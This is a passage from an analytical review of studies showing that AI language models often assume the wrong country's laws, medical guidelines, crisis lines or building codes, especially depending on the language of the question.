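In Chinese, the overall share of replies using only Chinese rules barely changed, because it rose from 42.9% to 58.8% among the American models and fell from 61.7% to 46.1% among the Chinese ones. More than two fifths of the replies in Chinese still gave general principles, so the models often met the demand for "one answer" with one general statement. Wang and Suresh don't explain why this happened so much more in Chinese than in English.

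### American and Chinese models behave alike

In the audit, the language of the prompt had far more influence on which country's rules a model assumed than where its developer is based. When prompted in Chinese, the American models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each gave 180 replies across the three conditions, and none relied only on American rules. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B likewise never relied only on Chinese rules when prompted in English.

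With no added prompt, the Chinese models answered English prompts with American rules about twice as often as with Chinese ones (16.1% against 7.8%). When they had to give one answer, they chose American rules 81.1% of the time, more often than the American models did (69.6%). Someone in Australia who writes in English therefore can't avoid the American default by switching to a Chinese chatbot.

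The developer's country still made some difference. When prompts were in Chinese and didn't force a choice, the Chinese models defaulted to China more often than the American models did. When prompts were in English, the Chinese models compared countries in 61.1% of replies, against 35.0% for the American models.

Across the three conditions combined, GPT-5.4 used only American rules in 25.0% of its English replies, compared with 53.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.

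### How firm the findings are

The direction of the effect is well supported. Under each of the three conditions, all seven models used Chinese rules more often when asked in Chinese and American rules more often when asked in English. If language made no difference, each pattern would appear in all seven models by chance about once in 128 tries.

The size of the effect is less certain because there were only seven models. Wang and Suresh estimated the uncertainty by resampling the models and topics 5,000 times and recalculating the results. With no added prompt, the American models applied Chinese rules 42.5 percentage points more often when asked in Chinese than when asked in English, with a 95% interval from 17.1 to 65.0.

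This wide range reflects real differences between the models. When Wang and Suresh recalculated the average with one model left out at a time, the American group's average ranged from 33.3 to 54.4 points, so one of the four models must have had a gap of only about 7 points and another a gap of about 70. The claim that the Chinese default is stronger than the American one therefore holds for the Chinese models tested, but for American models it depends on the model.

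One person labelled all the replies, so a second bilingual coder labelled 150 of them independently. The two agreed on 125, or 83.3% (Cohen's kappa 0.78). Their agreement was far better than the agreement on US bias in WildSEEK, probably because deciding which country's rules a reply uses is easier than deciding whether it flagged them clearly enough.

The prompts are a more serious limitation. "The structure of the personal income tax system" reads like the title of an encyclopedia article, which would naturally compare countries. A worker who asks "How much notice does my boss have to give me?" wants one number. Models may be more likely to give that worker a single country's rule, or more likely to ask where they live, and the audit's results don't show which. The audit also stops after one reply, whereas a real user might mention the country in the next message.

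Some hints about the country arguably remained in the wording too. The English prompts use the American spelling "labor", and one asks about "labor unions", which a British worker would call trade unions. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One also contains *xingzheng fuyi* ("administrative reconsideration"), a procedure under a mainland Chinese statute. British spelling or traditional characters might have produced different defaults. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that translated wording and hidden instructions from the companies could contribute to the difference, and they don't attribute all of it to language.

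The tests covered only English and Chinese, so the strength of the effect in other languages, such as Arabic or Hindi, is unknown. Spanish and French are each spoken in many countries, so a model that follows the language still has to choose which country's rules to apply. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models tend to favour large or rich countries.

### People who live in one country and write in the language of another

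A default based on language most clearly harms people whose language doesn't match where they live. Suppose a student from Shanghai works part-time in Manchester and asks in Chinese about overtime. A model that behaves like the average one in the audit has about an even chance of relying on Chinese labour law alone. But British law binds the student's employer, so the answer could lead the student to expect money that isn't due or to overlook a right that exists.

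Rewriting the question in English wouldn't reliably help. Only 5 of the 420 English replies with no added prompt relied on the rules of a single country other than the United States or China, so at most five used British rules alone. The student would have a better chance of seeing the British rule in a comparison, if the model included Britain, but would also have almost a one in four chance of getting American rules alone.

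The models do no better for people in other places where Chinese is widely spoken. Only one of the 420 replies to Chinese prompts used the rules of another single jurisdiction, so the models almost never answered for Singapore alone, although many Singaporeans read and write simplified Chinese.

Wang and Suresh argue that newcomers are especially at risk because they know little about local institutions and may not realise that an answer describes the wrong ones. But a recent arrival from China will probably recognise the name of a Chinese ministry or statute and see that the answer is about China. The risk is greater when a reply gives only a number or a deadline, or when the reader grew up outside China speaking Chinese at home and knows neither country's institutions well.

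No one knows how often this leads to a bad decision. Wang and Suresh studied replies without involving users, so they can't say whether people would notice that a reply assumed the wrong country, believe the reply or act on it.

### American tax advice in Canada

English speakers outside the United States are the other large group at risk. A few of their cases have reached the press and the courts, but this evidence is anecdotal, and much of it concerns other kinds of error.

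The Canadian tax case that Wang and Suresh cite comes from *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, an article in the small-business magazine CanadianSME. Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, describes a business owner who was convinced that a certain tax-planning technique would work. The client showed the firm the prompt and the AI model's response, which was clearly about American tax rules. Lewis says the client "understandably didn't realize the distinction" and that following the plan could have caused problems with the tax return.

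This case is a clear example of a foreign rule that looked local to the reader, but it involves only one client, and the accountant caught the mistake in time. In the same article, one accountant describes incorporation advice that ignored the owner's circumstances, and another describes a tool that counted personal spending as business expenses. Neither story involves another country's rules. The article also comes from Dext, a bookkeeping software company, and ends by promoting Dext's own AI product for accountants.

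According to CanadianSME, Dext's survey of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers found that half of businesses had lost money through incorrect AI advice. Fintech.ca's *Accountants Warn AI Financial Advice Is Costing Businesses Money* (2026) more believably reports that half of the accountants *knew of* businesses that had. An accountant with hundreds of clients needs only one such case to answer yes. Neither article gives the number of losses that came from applying American rules.

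Independent reporting confirms that the errors are common, but not that they come from applying another country's rules. In *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop*, an article for the Canadian business news site The Logic, Balakrishnan (2026) reports that only 7% of those surveyed had never encountered a mistake made by a public AI tool. Most of the mistakes concerned business expenses and payroll. A financial adviser in British Columbia told Balakrishnan that chatbots often get Canadian rules wrong, including those on capital gains and on withdrawals from registered retirement savings plans. The article gives no example of a chatbot applying an American rule. Some of the errors may be American rules that nobody recognised as American, but they could equally come from gaps in the chatbots' knowledge of Canadian rules.

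### Foreign law in courts and tribunals

For British employment disputes, Wang and Suresh rely on a guide from the vendor Yerty that warns that general chatbots bring in law from the wrong country. Better sources show that AI is causing trouble in British employment tribunals, but they describe a different problem.

In June 2026 the presidents of the employment tribunals in England and Wales and in Scotland told judges to be stricter with applications for interim relief, a remedy that can keep a dismissed worker's pay going until the full hearing. Canadian Lawyer's *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* explains that the remedy is available only in limited kinds of unfair dismissal claim. *Judges warn that AI-generated claims for interim relief are clogging up* (2026), a note from the barristers' chambers 42BR, reports that claims rose from about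 20 a year nationally to about 20 a month in each regional office. The claimants, or their chatbots, used the right country's law but were wrong about when it applies.

American spelling in a British claim isn't good evidence that the model applied American law, because a model can describe British law correctly and still write "labor". In *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know*, McIlveen lists American spelling among the signs that a claim was written with AI, alongside citations to cases that don't exist.

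An Irish planning dispute is firmer evidence of foreign law in a court filing. In *Reddan -v- An Bord Pleanála* (2025), a man without a lawyer asked the High Court for permission to challenge the approval of a golf club's plans. His filing described an architect's statement as "subordination to perjury", according to *AI in Litigation*, an account of the case by the Irish law firm William Fry. The court said that Irish law has no such phrase and that it probably came from Scottish or American law. It looks like a garbled form of "subornation of perjury", the offence of persuading someone to lie under oath.

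The man said he had found the principle while doing legal research online, and the court thought it had "all the hallmarks" of ChatGPT or a similar tool. The use of AI is therefore only a plausible inference. The filing failed because its allegations were too weak, and the foreign phrase was only one part of it, so it is hard to say that the wrong country's law hurt his case.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that chatbots' answers about the law often draw heavily on American and outdated law, although some tools are said to distinguish it from the law of England and Wales. Its list of signs that a document may be AI-written includes unfamiliar citations, "sometimes from the US", and references to overseas cases. The warning suggests that the judiciary has seen this problem and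 expects to see more of it, but the guidance gives no examples or figures.

*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review by the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, covers 520 cases in ten jurisdictions where the official record mentions known or suspected use of AI. It sorts the problems into four themes: false citations, flawed reasoning, defective documents and sheer volume. Foreign law isn't a separate theme, so the review doesn't show how many filings were based on it, and some could be hidden among the irrelevant arguments.

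Of the 520 cases, 319 are from the United States, where a tendency to assume American law would rarely show. The rest probably understate the problem too, because a court can disregard a bad argument without recording that it was based on another country's law.

A count of bad AI advice can't be used as a count of wrong-country advice, because some bad advice cites the right country's law. In one of the Australian cases in the review, a man called Deysel asked ChatGPT about the end of his job, and it suggested a claim under section 365 of Australia's Fair Work Act. The provision is real and from the right country, but the Fair Work Commission could find no basis for the advice and called the case hopeless.

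### A consumer test in Britain

In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools with 40 everyday questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts reviewed 228 answers and gave the tools overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. If models often gave British consumers American rules, these answers would be likely to show it.

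Most of the published examples are British rules that the tools got wrong. When the researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot failed to point out that the limit for this tax-free savings account was £20,000. Three tools misunderstood a British code on broadband speeds that only some providers have signed. None of the examples in the press release involves an American rule.

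That is mildly reassuring, but the tools had a lot of help. The researchers used a British internet address, which can reveal the user's location to a chatbot or its search engine, and words such as "ISA" point to Britain. Wang and Suresh sent their prompts without any such clues. The two results are compatible, because a tool may default to American rules when English is its only clue and still find the right country when it has others.

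One mistake in the test comes closer to a silent default. When asked whether travel insurance is necessary, ChatGPT replied that it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. The answer didn't mention that this rule applies only to travellers who need a visa. According to Which?, British residents don't need one.

In a fuller account of the test, Which? reports that the tools also commonly missed differences between the rules in different parts of the United Kingdom, particularly on legal questions. The language of the question doesn't show which rules apply, because people in Glasgow and London both write in English, and a British internet address may not be enough either. Which? advises people to say whether they mean Scotland or England and Wales.

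## Do models give health guidance meant for another country?

Medical guidelines often differ between countries, even though doctors draw on much the same research. To find patients whose weak bones put them at high risk of a fracture, the American guideline uses bone density and a calculator that takes about ten facts about the patient. The guideline for German-speaking countries uses about fifty facts on top of bone density, sex and age. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), which compares the two, attributes such differences to culture, money and preference as well as to evidence.

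A model that picks the wrong country's guideline can give advice that is medically reasonable but doesn't fit the patient's health system. In the most direct test, three models followed the American guideline in nine out of ten cases where it conflicted with another country's and the question named neither. When told which guideline to use, they still did much worse with the other countries' guidelines than with the American one. The gap was smaller in most studies of other specialties, and in one study a model did better on British guidelines than on American ones. Some chatbots have also given a phone number for the wrong country to people who said they were suicidal.

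### Thirty cases where guidelines conflict

The direct test comes from neuroradiology, the use of scans to examine the brain and spine. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), most of whom work in Lille, invented 30 cases based on their hospital experience. In each case, an American professional society recommends one thing and a French, British, Canadian or European society recommends another. The two might disagree on whether to scan at all, which kind of scan to use, when to do it or how to set up the machine.

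They gave the cases to OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China, without naming a guideline. All three models followed the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. When the researchers translated the cases into French, o3 followed it in 26, DeepSeek in 25 and Mistral in 24. They repeated the test a day later with consistent results.

Writing in French therefore changed very little, whereas Wang and Suresh found that writing in Chinese made models much more likely to apply Chinese rules. This may be partly because the alternative to the American guideline wasn't always French. If a case sets an American recommendation against a British one, a question in French gives the model no reason to choose the British one. The model developed in France was also no more likely than the others to depart from American practice.

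Two radiologists graded the answers and agreed on 93% of them. They recorded which guideline each answer matched, but not whether the answer named it. The 90% is therefore the share of answers that matched American guidance, and some of those answers may have said that the guidance was American.

### CT or MRI first for a suspected stroke

One conflict that Bazerbachi and colleagues discuss is over which scan to do first for a patient with a suspected stroke. Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery, and doctors can give a drug to dissolve it. The drug is dangerous if the cause is bleeding, so doctors have to rule that out first. American protocols start with a CT scan, which does this quickly. French and Korean protocols put more weight on an early MRI, which helps establish the cause of the stroke and predict how well the patient will recover.

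Suppose a junior doctor in Lille asks a model which scan to order, and it recommends CT. That is acceptable medicine, and an American hospital would probably do the same. But the hospital in Lille may have organised its scanners, staff and later treatment decisions around MRI, so the patient might need a second scan or wait longer for a decision. Bazerbachi and colleagues describe the risk as disruption of a whole chain of care. The doctor also faces a legal risk, because French malpractice law compares a doctor with a reasonable doctor working in France.

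### What happened when the researchers named or supplied the guideline

In the next experiment, the researchers told each model which guideline to follow, for example "Answer using the New Orleans Head CT Criteria guideline." Each model answered every case twice, once with the American guideline and once with the other. The researchers then repeated this with web search, and again with the full guideline attached as a PDF. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30.

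| Model | Guideline | Named only | Named, with web search | Named, with PDF attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | American | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| o3 | Other | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | American | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| Mistral Large | Other | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | American | 26 | 24 | 28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Other | 9 | 15 | 26 |

Given only a guideline's name, the models got 77% to 87% of answers right for American guidelines, but only 30% to 37% for the others. Web search more than doubled o3's score on the other guidelines and raised Mistral's by nearly as much. DeepSeek gained less, and the researchers don't count its gain as an improvement.

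Attaching the PDF worked best for all three models. Over both kinds of guideline, o3 reached 95.0%, DeepSeek 90.0% and Mistral 86.7%. (The paper's abstract puts all three above 90%, which doesn't match its own results.)

The comparison is flawed because the researchers ran the search and PDF tests on the companies' public chat websites but ran the other tests through the companies' programming interfaces. The websites may add hidden instructions that could account for some of the improvement, though this seems unlikely to explain a rise from 9 correct answers to 26.

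### Missing knowledge or a preference for American practice?

The experiment roughly separates selection errors from knowledge gaps. With no guideline named, each model gave the non-American answer in at most 3 of the 30 cases. With the right guideline named, each did so in 9 to 11, so about 6 to 8 cases per model look like selection errors. Attaching the guideline's text corrected another 15 to 17, probably because the models didn't know, or couldn't recall, what those guidelines recommend. The last 3 to 6 answers were wrong even with the document attached. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that the websites may have converted the PDFs badly or that the models failed to find the relevant passage in a long text.

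This split is only approximate. A full document in the prompt could overcome a preference for American practice that a name alone couldn't, in which case some of the 15 to 17 were selection errors. One could test this by asking the model, without describing a patient, what the guideline recommends, or by checking, as Mor-Lan and colleagues did, whether the wrong answers are the American ones.

The prompts named the guideline, but a doctor is more likely to mention working in France than to name the guideline that applies. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done if told only the country.

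o3 matched the American guidelines about as often when nobody mentioned a guideline (27 cases) as when it was told to follow them (23 cases). The difference is small enough to be chance.

### A model built for medicine

Bazerbachi and colleagues later tested MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. When they named no guideline, the model followed the American one in 19 of the 30 cases in English and the other in none. The remaining 11 answers matched neither. In French, it followed the American guideline in 18 cases and the other in 2.

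Naming the guideline helped MedGemma less than it helped the larger models. In English, MedGemma got 15 of the 30 American answers right and 1 of the others. In French, it got 16 of the American answers right and 5 of the others. The researchers didn't try web search or attached PDFs because the model doesn't support them.

The researchers conclude that specialised medical models may be worse at following guidelines. The results are consistent with that, but MedGemma is also much smaller than DeepSeek R1, with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) compared with 671 billion. A general model as small as MedGemma might have done just as badly.

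### How far the 90% applies

The researchers kept only cases in which guidelines conflict, so their 90% isn't the share of all medical questions to which models give a distinctively American answer. On many questions the guidelines agree, so following the American one isn't a mistake. The researchers also note that neuroradiology has unusually many guidelines, some of them contradictory, and that other specialties might show a smaller effect.

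The sample of 30 cases is small, so a score of 9 out of 30 has a 95% interval of 17% to 48%. Even so, the gap in scores between American and other guidelines was too large in all three models to be plausibly due to chance. The three large models date from early 2025 or earlier, and developers have replaced them several times since.

The grading also measured agreement with a guideline, not patient outcomes. Bazerbachi and colleagues acknowledge that patients could sometimes do better with advice that departs from the local guideline.

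### Newer models on a wider range of diseases

A much larger test, by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), covers more of medicine and more recent models. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* uses *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors that has American and International editions. For 82 topics, the researchers had one of Google's Gemini models find differences between the editions and invent a patient for each difference. This produced 731 cases, each with an American and an International answer. They told the models being tested which region the patient was in, so the experiment measures mistakes that remain after the user names the place.

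One of the cases is a 46-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes but is otherwise at low risk. Her chance of developing cardiovascular disease over the next ten years is 4.5%, according to the British calculator QRISK3. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for every diabetic aged 40 to 75, whatever the calculated risk. The International edition follows the British guideline, under which doctors routinely offer the drug only if the risk is at least 10%. American and British doctors would therefore correctly give her different advice about taking a statin.

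Across seven Gemini models, answers were right 11.1 percentage points more often for the American version of a case than for the International one. The first two rows of this table are calculated from the averages and changes that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

| What the model received | Correct, American version | Correct, International version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case and the region | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
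| Also web search results | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| Also the matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

As in the French study, supplying the right text helped more than searching the web, but neither closed the gap completely. The larger models nearly closed it when given the matching edition, so most of the remaining gap evidently comes from the smaller ones. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the wrong edition, scores fell sharply on both versions. A chatbot that looks up the wrong country's guideline can therefore do worse than one that looks up nothing.

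Most worryingly, they observed that the models sometimes used local vocabulary while applying American criteria. An answer might mention the NHS, the emergency number 999 or Hartmann's solution, the British name for a common intravenous fluid, and still use a more typically American threshold for diagnosis or treatment. A British reader who judges the answer by its vocabulary would be wrongly reassured. Correct British drug names and laboratory units don't show that the guidance is British either, because a model can translate them without changing the recommendation.

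The 11-point gap is much smaller than the gaps of 40 to 57 points found in neuroradiology when the researchers named the guideline. Newer models may know more about other countries' medicine, but the two tests are too different to show it. The International edition includes American guidelines among its sources, so its answers are less foreign than those in the French study. Bergamaschi and colleagues also named a region and graded whole treatment plans, whereas the French team named a specific document.

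Gemini models found the differences between editions, wrote the patient cases and graded the answers. The researchers say doctors still need to check the grading of these regional cases. They tested only Google's Flash and Flash Lite models, so the results may not hold for larger models or other companies' models.

### Antibiotics in four countries

"American" and "International" are broad categories, and a study of antibiotics shows large differences among countries outside the United States. Antibiotic guidelines depend partly on which drugs the local bacteria resist, so two countries' guidelines may differ for sound medical reasons. *GP or ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 24 cases from general practice, such as a sore throat or a urinary tract infection, and compared the answers with the guidelines of the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Norway.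 All the questions were in English. The results given here are averages over the six models.

| Country | Right antibiotic | Right dose and duration | Correct guideline cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85% | 40% | 73% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 31% | 60% |
| Ireland | 83% | 18% | 20% |
| Norway | 56% | 6% | 8% |

The models often chose a suitable drug for an Irish patient but rarely cited the Irish guideline or gave its dose and duration. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the choice of drug tends to be similar across countries. National guidelines matter more for the details, and scores on those fall steeply from the United States to Norway. The prompts named Ireland and Norway, so gaps in the models' knowledge are a likely cause. Ireland's low scores also show that using English isn't enough for a country to score as well as the United States.

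Family doctors did much better at finding the right document. One doctor from each country answered the same cases, and all four cited the correct national guideline every time. Their scores on dose and duration were lower, from 50% to 75%.

The American scores seem to come from prompts that named no country. If so, GPT-4o defaulted strongly to American guidance, citing the correct American guideline in all 24 cases without anyone saying that the patient was American. These answers did name their source, though, because the prompt asked for it.

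Not every model favoured the United States. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92% on the British guidelines and 85% on the American ones. It gave the correct British dose and duration in 92% of cases, and the correct American ones in 50%. For Gemini and Llama, the overall American and British scores were within two points of each other. With 24 cases, each answer is worth about four points, so small differences mean little. Claude's result still shows that a model can match or exceed its American score on another country's guidelines, at least for a country as well documented as Britain. Claude scored only 58% on Norway's guidelines.

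### Cancer guidelines and the developer's country

A model told to act as an expert from one country can also fail to follow that country's guidelines. In *The imitation game*, researchers told models to act as a panel of German experts on sarcoma, a rare kind of cancer. Only one model, a version of Llama, drew more than half of its recommendations from the German guideline. DeepSeek R1 relied on the German guideline 25.7% of the time and on other guidelines 39.0% of the time.

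The harm was limited because most sarcoma guidelines share the same main recommendations, but the differences can still matter. European guidelines commonly recommend the drug tumour necrosis factor alpha for treating a tumour by passing medicine through one limb, but American regulators haven't approved the drug for this. A model that follows American practice might leave out a treatment that a German patient could have.

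A developer's country may affect what its model knows, even though it made no difference to the default in neuroradiology. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether models could name the guideline a recommendation came from. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat DeepSeek R1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on the guidelines of most regions and organisations, but not on those from mainland China. No model named the right title more than 60% of the time for any region. The neuroradiology cases included no Chinese guidelines, so they couldn't have shown whether DeepSeek does better on them.

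These studies don't separately test vaccination schedules or cancer-screening ages, although both differ between countries and patients themselves ask about them. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* describes vaccine advice as specific to a jurisdiction, but its benchmark is designed to measure factual accuracy, and an answer can be factually accurate but based on another country's schedule.

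### The language of the patient

The studies above mostly cover advice to doctors, and in the one that compared languages, French made little difference. A small experiment on advice to patients found a much larger effect. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong ran each prompt 30 times, then repeated the test with a sentence added to say the patient was in the United States.

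| Language | Emergency room advised, no location | Emergency room advised, US location |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally serious in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10, but its advice differed, and its written reasoning never mentioned a country. When Wong translated the Japanese prompt into English, the model advised the emergency room in 37% of runs, so the Japanese wording had not made the symptoms sound milder. Placing the patient in Tokyo in the English prompt lowered the rate of emergency room advice from 30% to 7%, and placing the patient in Mumbai lowered it to zero.

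Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's habits, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. The results for Tokyo and Mumbai support this, but the right-hand column of the table doesn't fit it well. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, all six languages should have produced about the same advice once the prompt said the patient was in the United States. Instead, the figures ranged from 40% to 97%, with English the lowest. One guess is that the model treats a patient who writes in Chinese from America as a traveller with no regular doctor. Wong tested one model and one set of symptoms, and didn't ask doctors in any of the countries what they would advise.

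The experiment still shows that models don't always fall back on American medicine. In Hindi, the model never advised going to the emergency room until the prompt mentioned the United States, so a Hindi speaker in San Francisco with these symptoms would not get that advice without mentioning the country.

The language of the *answer* can similarly affect which products a model recommends. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) includes an example in which Claude received the same English question about infant formula twice. It recommended brands sold in the United States, such as Similac and Enfamil, when it answered in English, and brands sold in Norway, such as Semper and Hipp, when it answered in Norwegian. The advice on preparing the formula was broadly the same. A parent in Oslo who prefers to read English would therefore get sound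 preparation advice but recommendations for brands sold in the United States.

### Crisis lines

Giving someone another country's crisis line is a more serious error than recommending a foreign brand of formula, because a person who needs a crisis line may not have the energy to look for another number. Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Five were general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the rest were designed for mental health. The researchers sent each one increasingly alarming messages based on a standard suicide risk scale.

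None of the chatbots responded adequately by the researchers' criteria. Of the 23 that suggested emergency help, 18 first gave a number for another country, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Most of the numbers were American, according to the university's account, *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Only just over half gave the right number after the researchers told them their own location.

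Few other studies have tested this. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies of chatbots and suicide, including the Polish one, and found a lack of cross-cultural evaluation across all of them. Much of the recent criticism concerns a more basic failure. Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at recognising distress but often don't refer the user to any help.

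Some of the best-known chatbots did better in a test from London. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (The Verge, December 2025), Robert Hart describes telling a range of chatbots that he was thinking of hurting himself and asking for a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave him correct British services. When he used software to make his connection appear to come from another country, they gave that country's correct numbers.

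Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI pointed him to American lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused to answer, then offered services in Florida after he reworded the message. Meta called this a technical fault, and the chatbot gave local help on a later attempt. Grok declined to discuss the matter but referred him to an international directory.

The chatbots generally gave suitable British services once Hart told them he was in the UK, so most of these were selection errors. Hart found that the chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all work out his location when he asked them. Claude therefore had access to his location but still gave an American line first, while ChatGPT and Gemini used it. For the others, experts told Hart that it would have been better to ask for his location before giving any number, rather than after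 giving a wrong one.

This was one journalist's test, and a chatbot's replies can vary between attempts. The results reflect both what the models learned in training and how companies build their products. Earkick, a mental health app, gave Hart only American numbers. Its co-founder said the app uses American contacts by default when it has no location. Another app, Ash, gave him only the American line in October. In December, the chatbot still gave that line, but a new box on the screen listed the correct British services.

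## What happens with building codes, technical standards and units?

Researchers have tested how well models know particular local codes, but nobody appears to have published a test of which building or wiring code a model assumes when the question names none. Researchers have also measured which units models use by default, and in the main study the models mostly used the units of the place they were asked about. A foreign unit does little harm if the answer states it. The risk comes from numbers without a unit and from unit names, such as "gallon", that stand for two different quantities.

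### How a technical code becomes binding

Expert bodies write many technical codes as *model codes*, which have no legal force until a government adopts them. The National Fire Protection Association produces the main American rules for wiring, the National Electrical Code, and revises them every three years, according to IEEE's *National electric code*. States and cities adopt new editions at different times and can amend them, so two neighbouring towns may enforce different rules. Canada's provinces likewise adopt the National Building Code, often with changes. The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structural design, let each country set some of the safety factors.

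A model can quote a clause accurately and still mislead the reader, because the clause may come from another country's code, from an edition that the reader's city has replaced or not yet adopted, or from a passage the city has amended.

In American houses, for example, a black wire is usually live, but in British houses wired before the mid-2000s, black is neutral and red is live. Newer British wiring uses blue for neutral and brown for live under BSI's *BS 7671*, the national standard for electrical installations. Someone in an old house in Leeds who asks a model which wire is live and reads "the black one" could get a fatal shock from the red one.

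Engineers know that they have to choose a code. Bradley, in *Wiring regulations go global*, warned British designers with contracts abroad that knowing the British rules was no longer enough. *Electrical Installation Requirements*, from the American electrical manufacturers' association NEMA, compares the American code with the international wiring rules, IEC 60364. Design software also makes the choice visible. MIDAS's *Design Code Option*, a help page for a structural engineering program, refers to four editions of the American concrete code, ACI 318, that the user can select. A chatbot has no menu of codes, so the user sees which one it used only if the reply names it.

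### One beam under two codes

Structural codes build in a safety margin in two places. They multiply the expected loads by factors that are usually above 1, and they may also reduce the calculated strength of the beam or column. Suppose a beam carries a permanent load of 20 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), from its own weight and the floor, and a live load of 5 kN/m, from people and furniture. The basic American combination, in the loading standard ASCE 7, gives a design load of

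$$1.2 \times 20 + 1.6 \times 5 = 32.0 \text{ kN/m}$$

The basic Eurocode combination, with the recommended factors, gives

$$1.35 \times 20 + 1.5 \times 5 = 34.5 \text{ kN/m}$$

The European figure is about 8% higher, but the Eurocode isn't always stricter. With a permanent load of 5 and a live load of 20, the American figure would be higher, at 38.0 against 36.75. An engineer therefore can't correct for the wrong code by adding a fixed percentage.

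The codes also adjust calculated strength differently. For a steel beam that bends without buckling sideways, the American steel code multiplies the calculated strength by 0.9. The Eurocode divides it by a recommended factor of 1.0, which leaves it unchanged. The table shows how strong the beam must be, before any reduction, under each combination of rules.

| Load factors | Strength factor | Strength needed |
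|---|---|---|
| American | American | 32.0 ÷ 0.9 = 35.6 kN/m |
| Eurocode | Eurocode | 34.5 ÷ 1.0 = 34.5 kN/m |
| American | Eurocode | 32.0 ÷ 1.0 = 32.0 kN/m |
| Eurocode | American | 34.5 ÷ 0.9 = 38.3 kN/m |

The two complete codes give results within about 3% of each other. With American loads and European strength, however, a beam could pass the check at 32.0 kN/m but fail under either complete code. The opposite mixture is safe but wastes steel. Each committee sets its code's load and strength factors to work together, so combining factors from two codes doesn't give the margin that either committee intended.

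This kind of error would be hard to spot in a model's long calculation because every factor would be genuine. It is unknown how often models make this error, but Bergamaschi and colleagues saw something similar in medicine, where answers combined British vocabulary with American thresholds.

### The Hong Kong fire safety test

The closest thing to a test of defaults is *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compiled 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions on Hong Kong's fire safety code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer who practise in Hong Kong checked them. Twelve models answered the multiple-choice questions, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode, giving 14 sets of results. Each set covers two versions of the prompt, one that named the Hong Kong code and one that didn't mention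 Hong Kong.

Grok 4 had the best score when the code was named (90%), and Gemini 3 in reasoning mode had the best score when it wasn't (86%). On average over the 14 sets, naming the code added only about 2.5 percentage points. Twelve scores rose, one stayed the same and one fell slightly.

These results don't show that the models rarely assume another country's code, because some of the questions have much the same answer everywhere. One asks whether an office can route its fire escape through a locked storeroom full of paper and solvents. The wrong options are bad ideas, such as adding exit signs and keeping the route, rather than rules from other countries, so a model that assumed American rules would have had no American answer to choose. Arif and colleagues' study of customs also suggests that multiple-choice questions understate how much naming the place matters.

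One of the test's open questions is whether a restaurant for 80 people can have a main door that opens inwards. In Hong Kong, the door must open in the direction of escape if it serves more than 30 people. The International Building Code, a model code that American states widely use, sets the threshold at 50. A language model that applied the American rule would still reach the right verdict, because 80 is above both thresholds. A restaurant for 40 would have made the test more revealing, because an inward-opening door would break the Hong Kong rule but not the American one.

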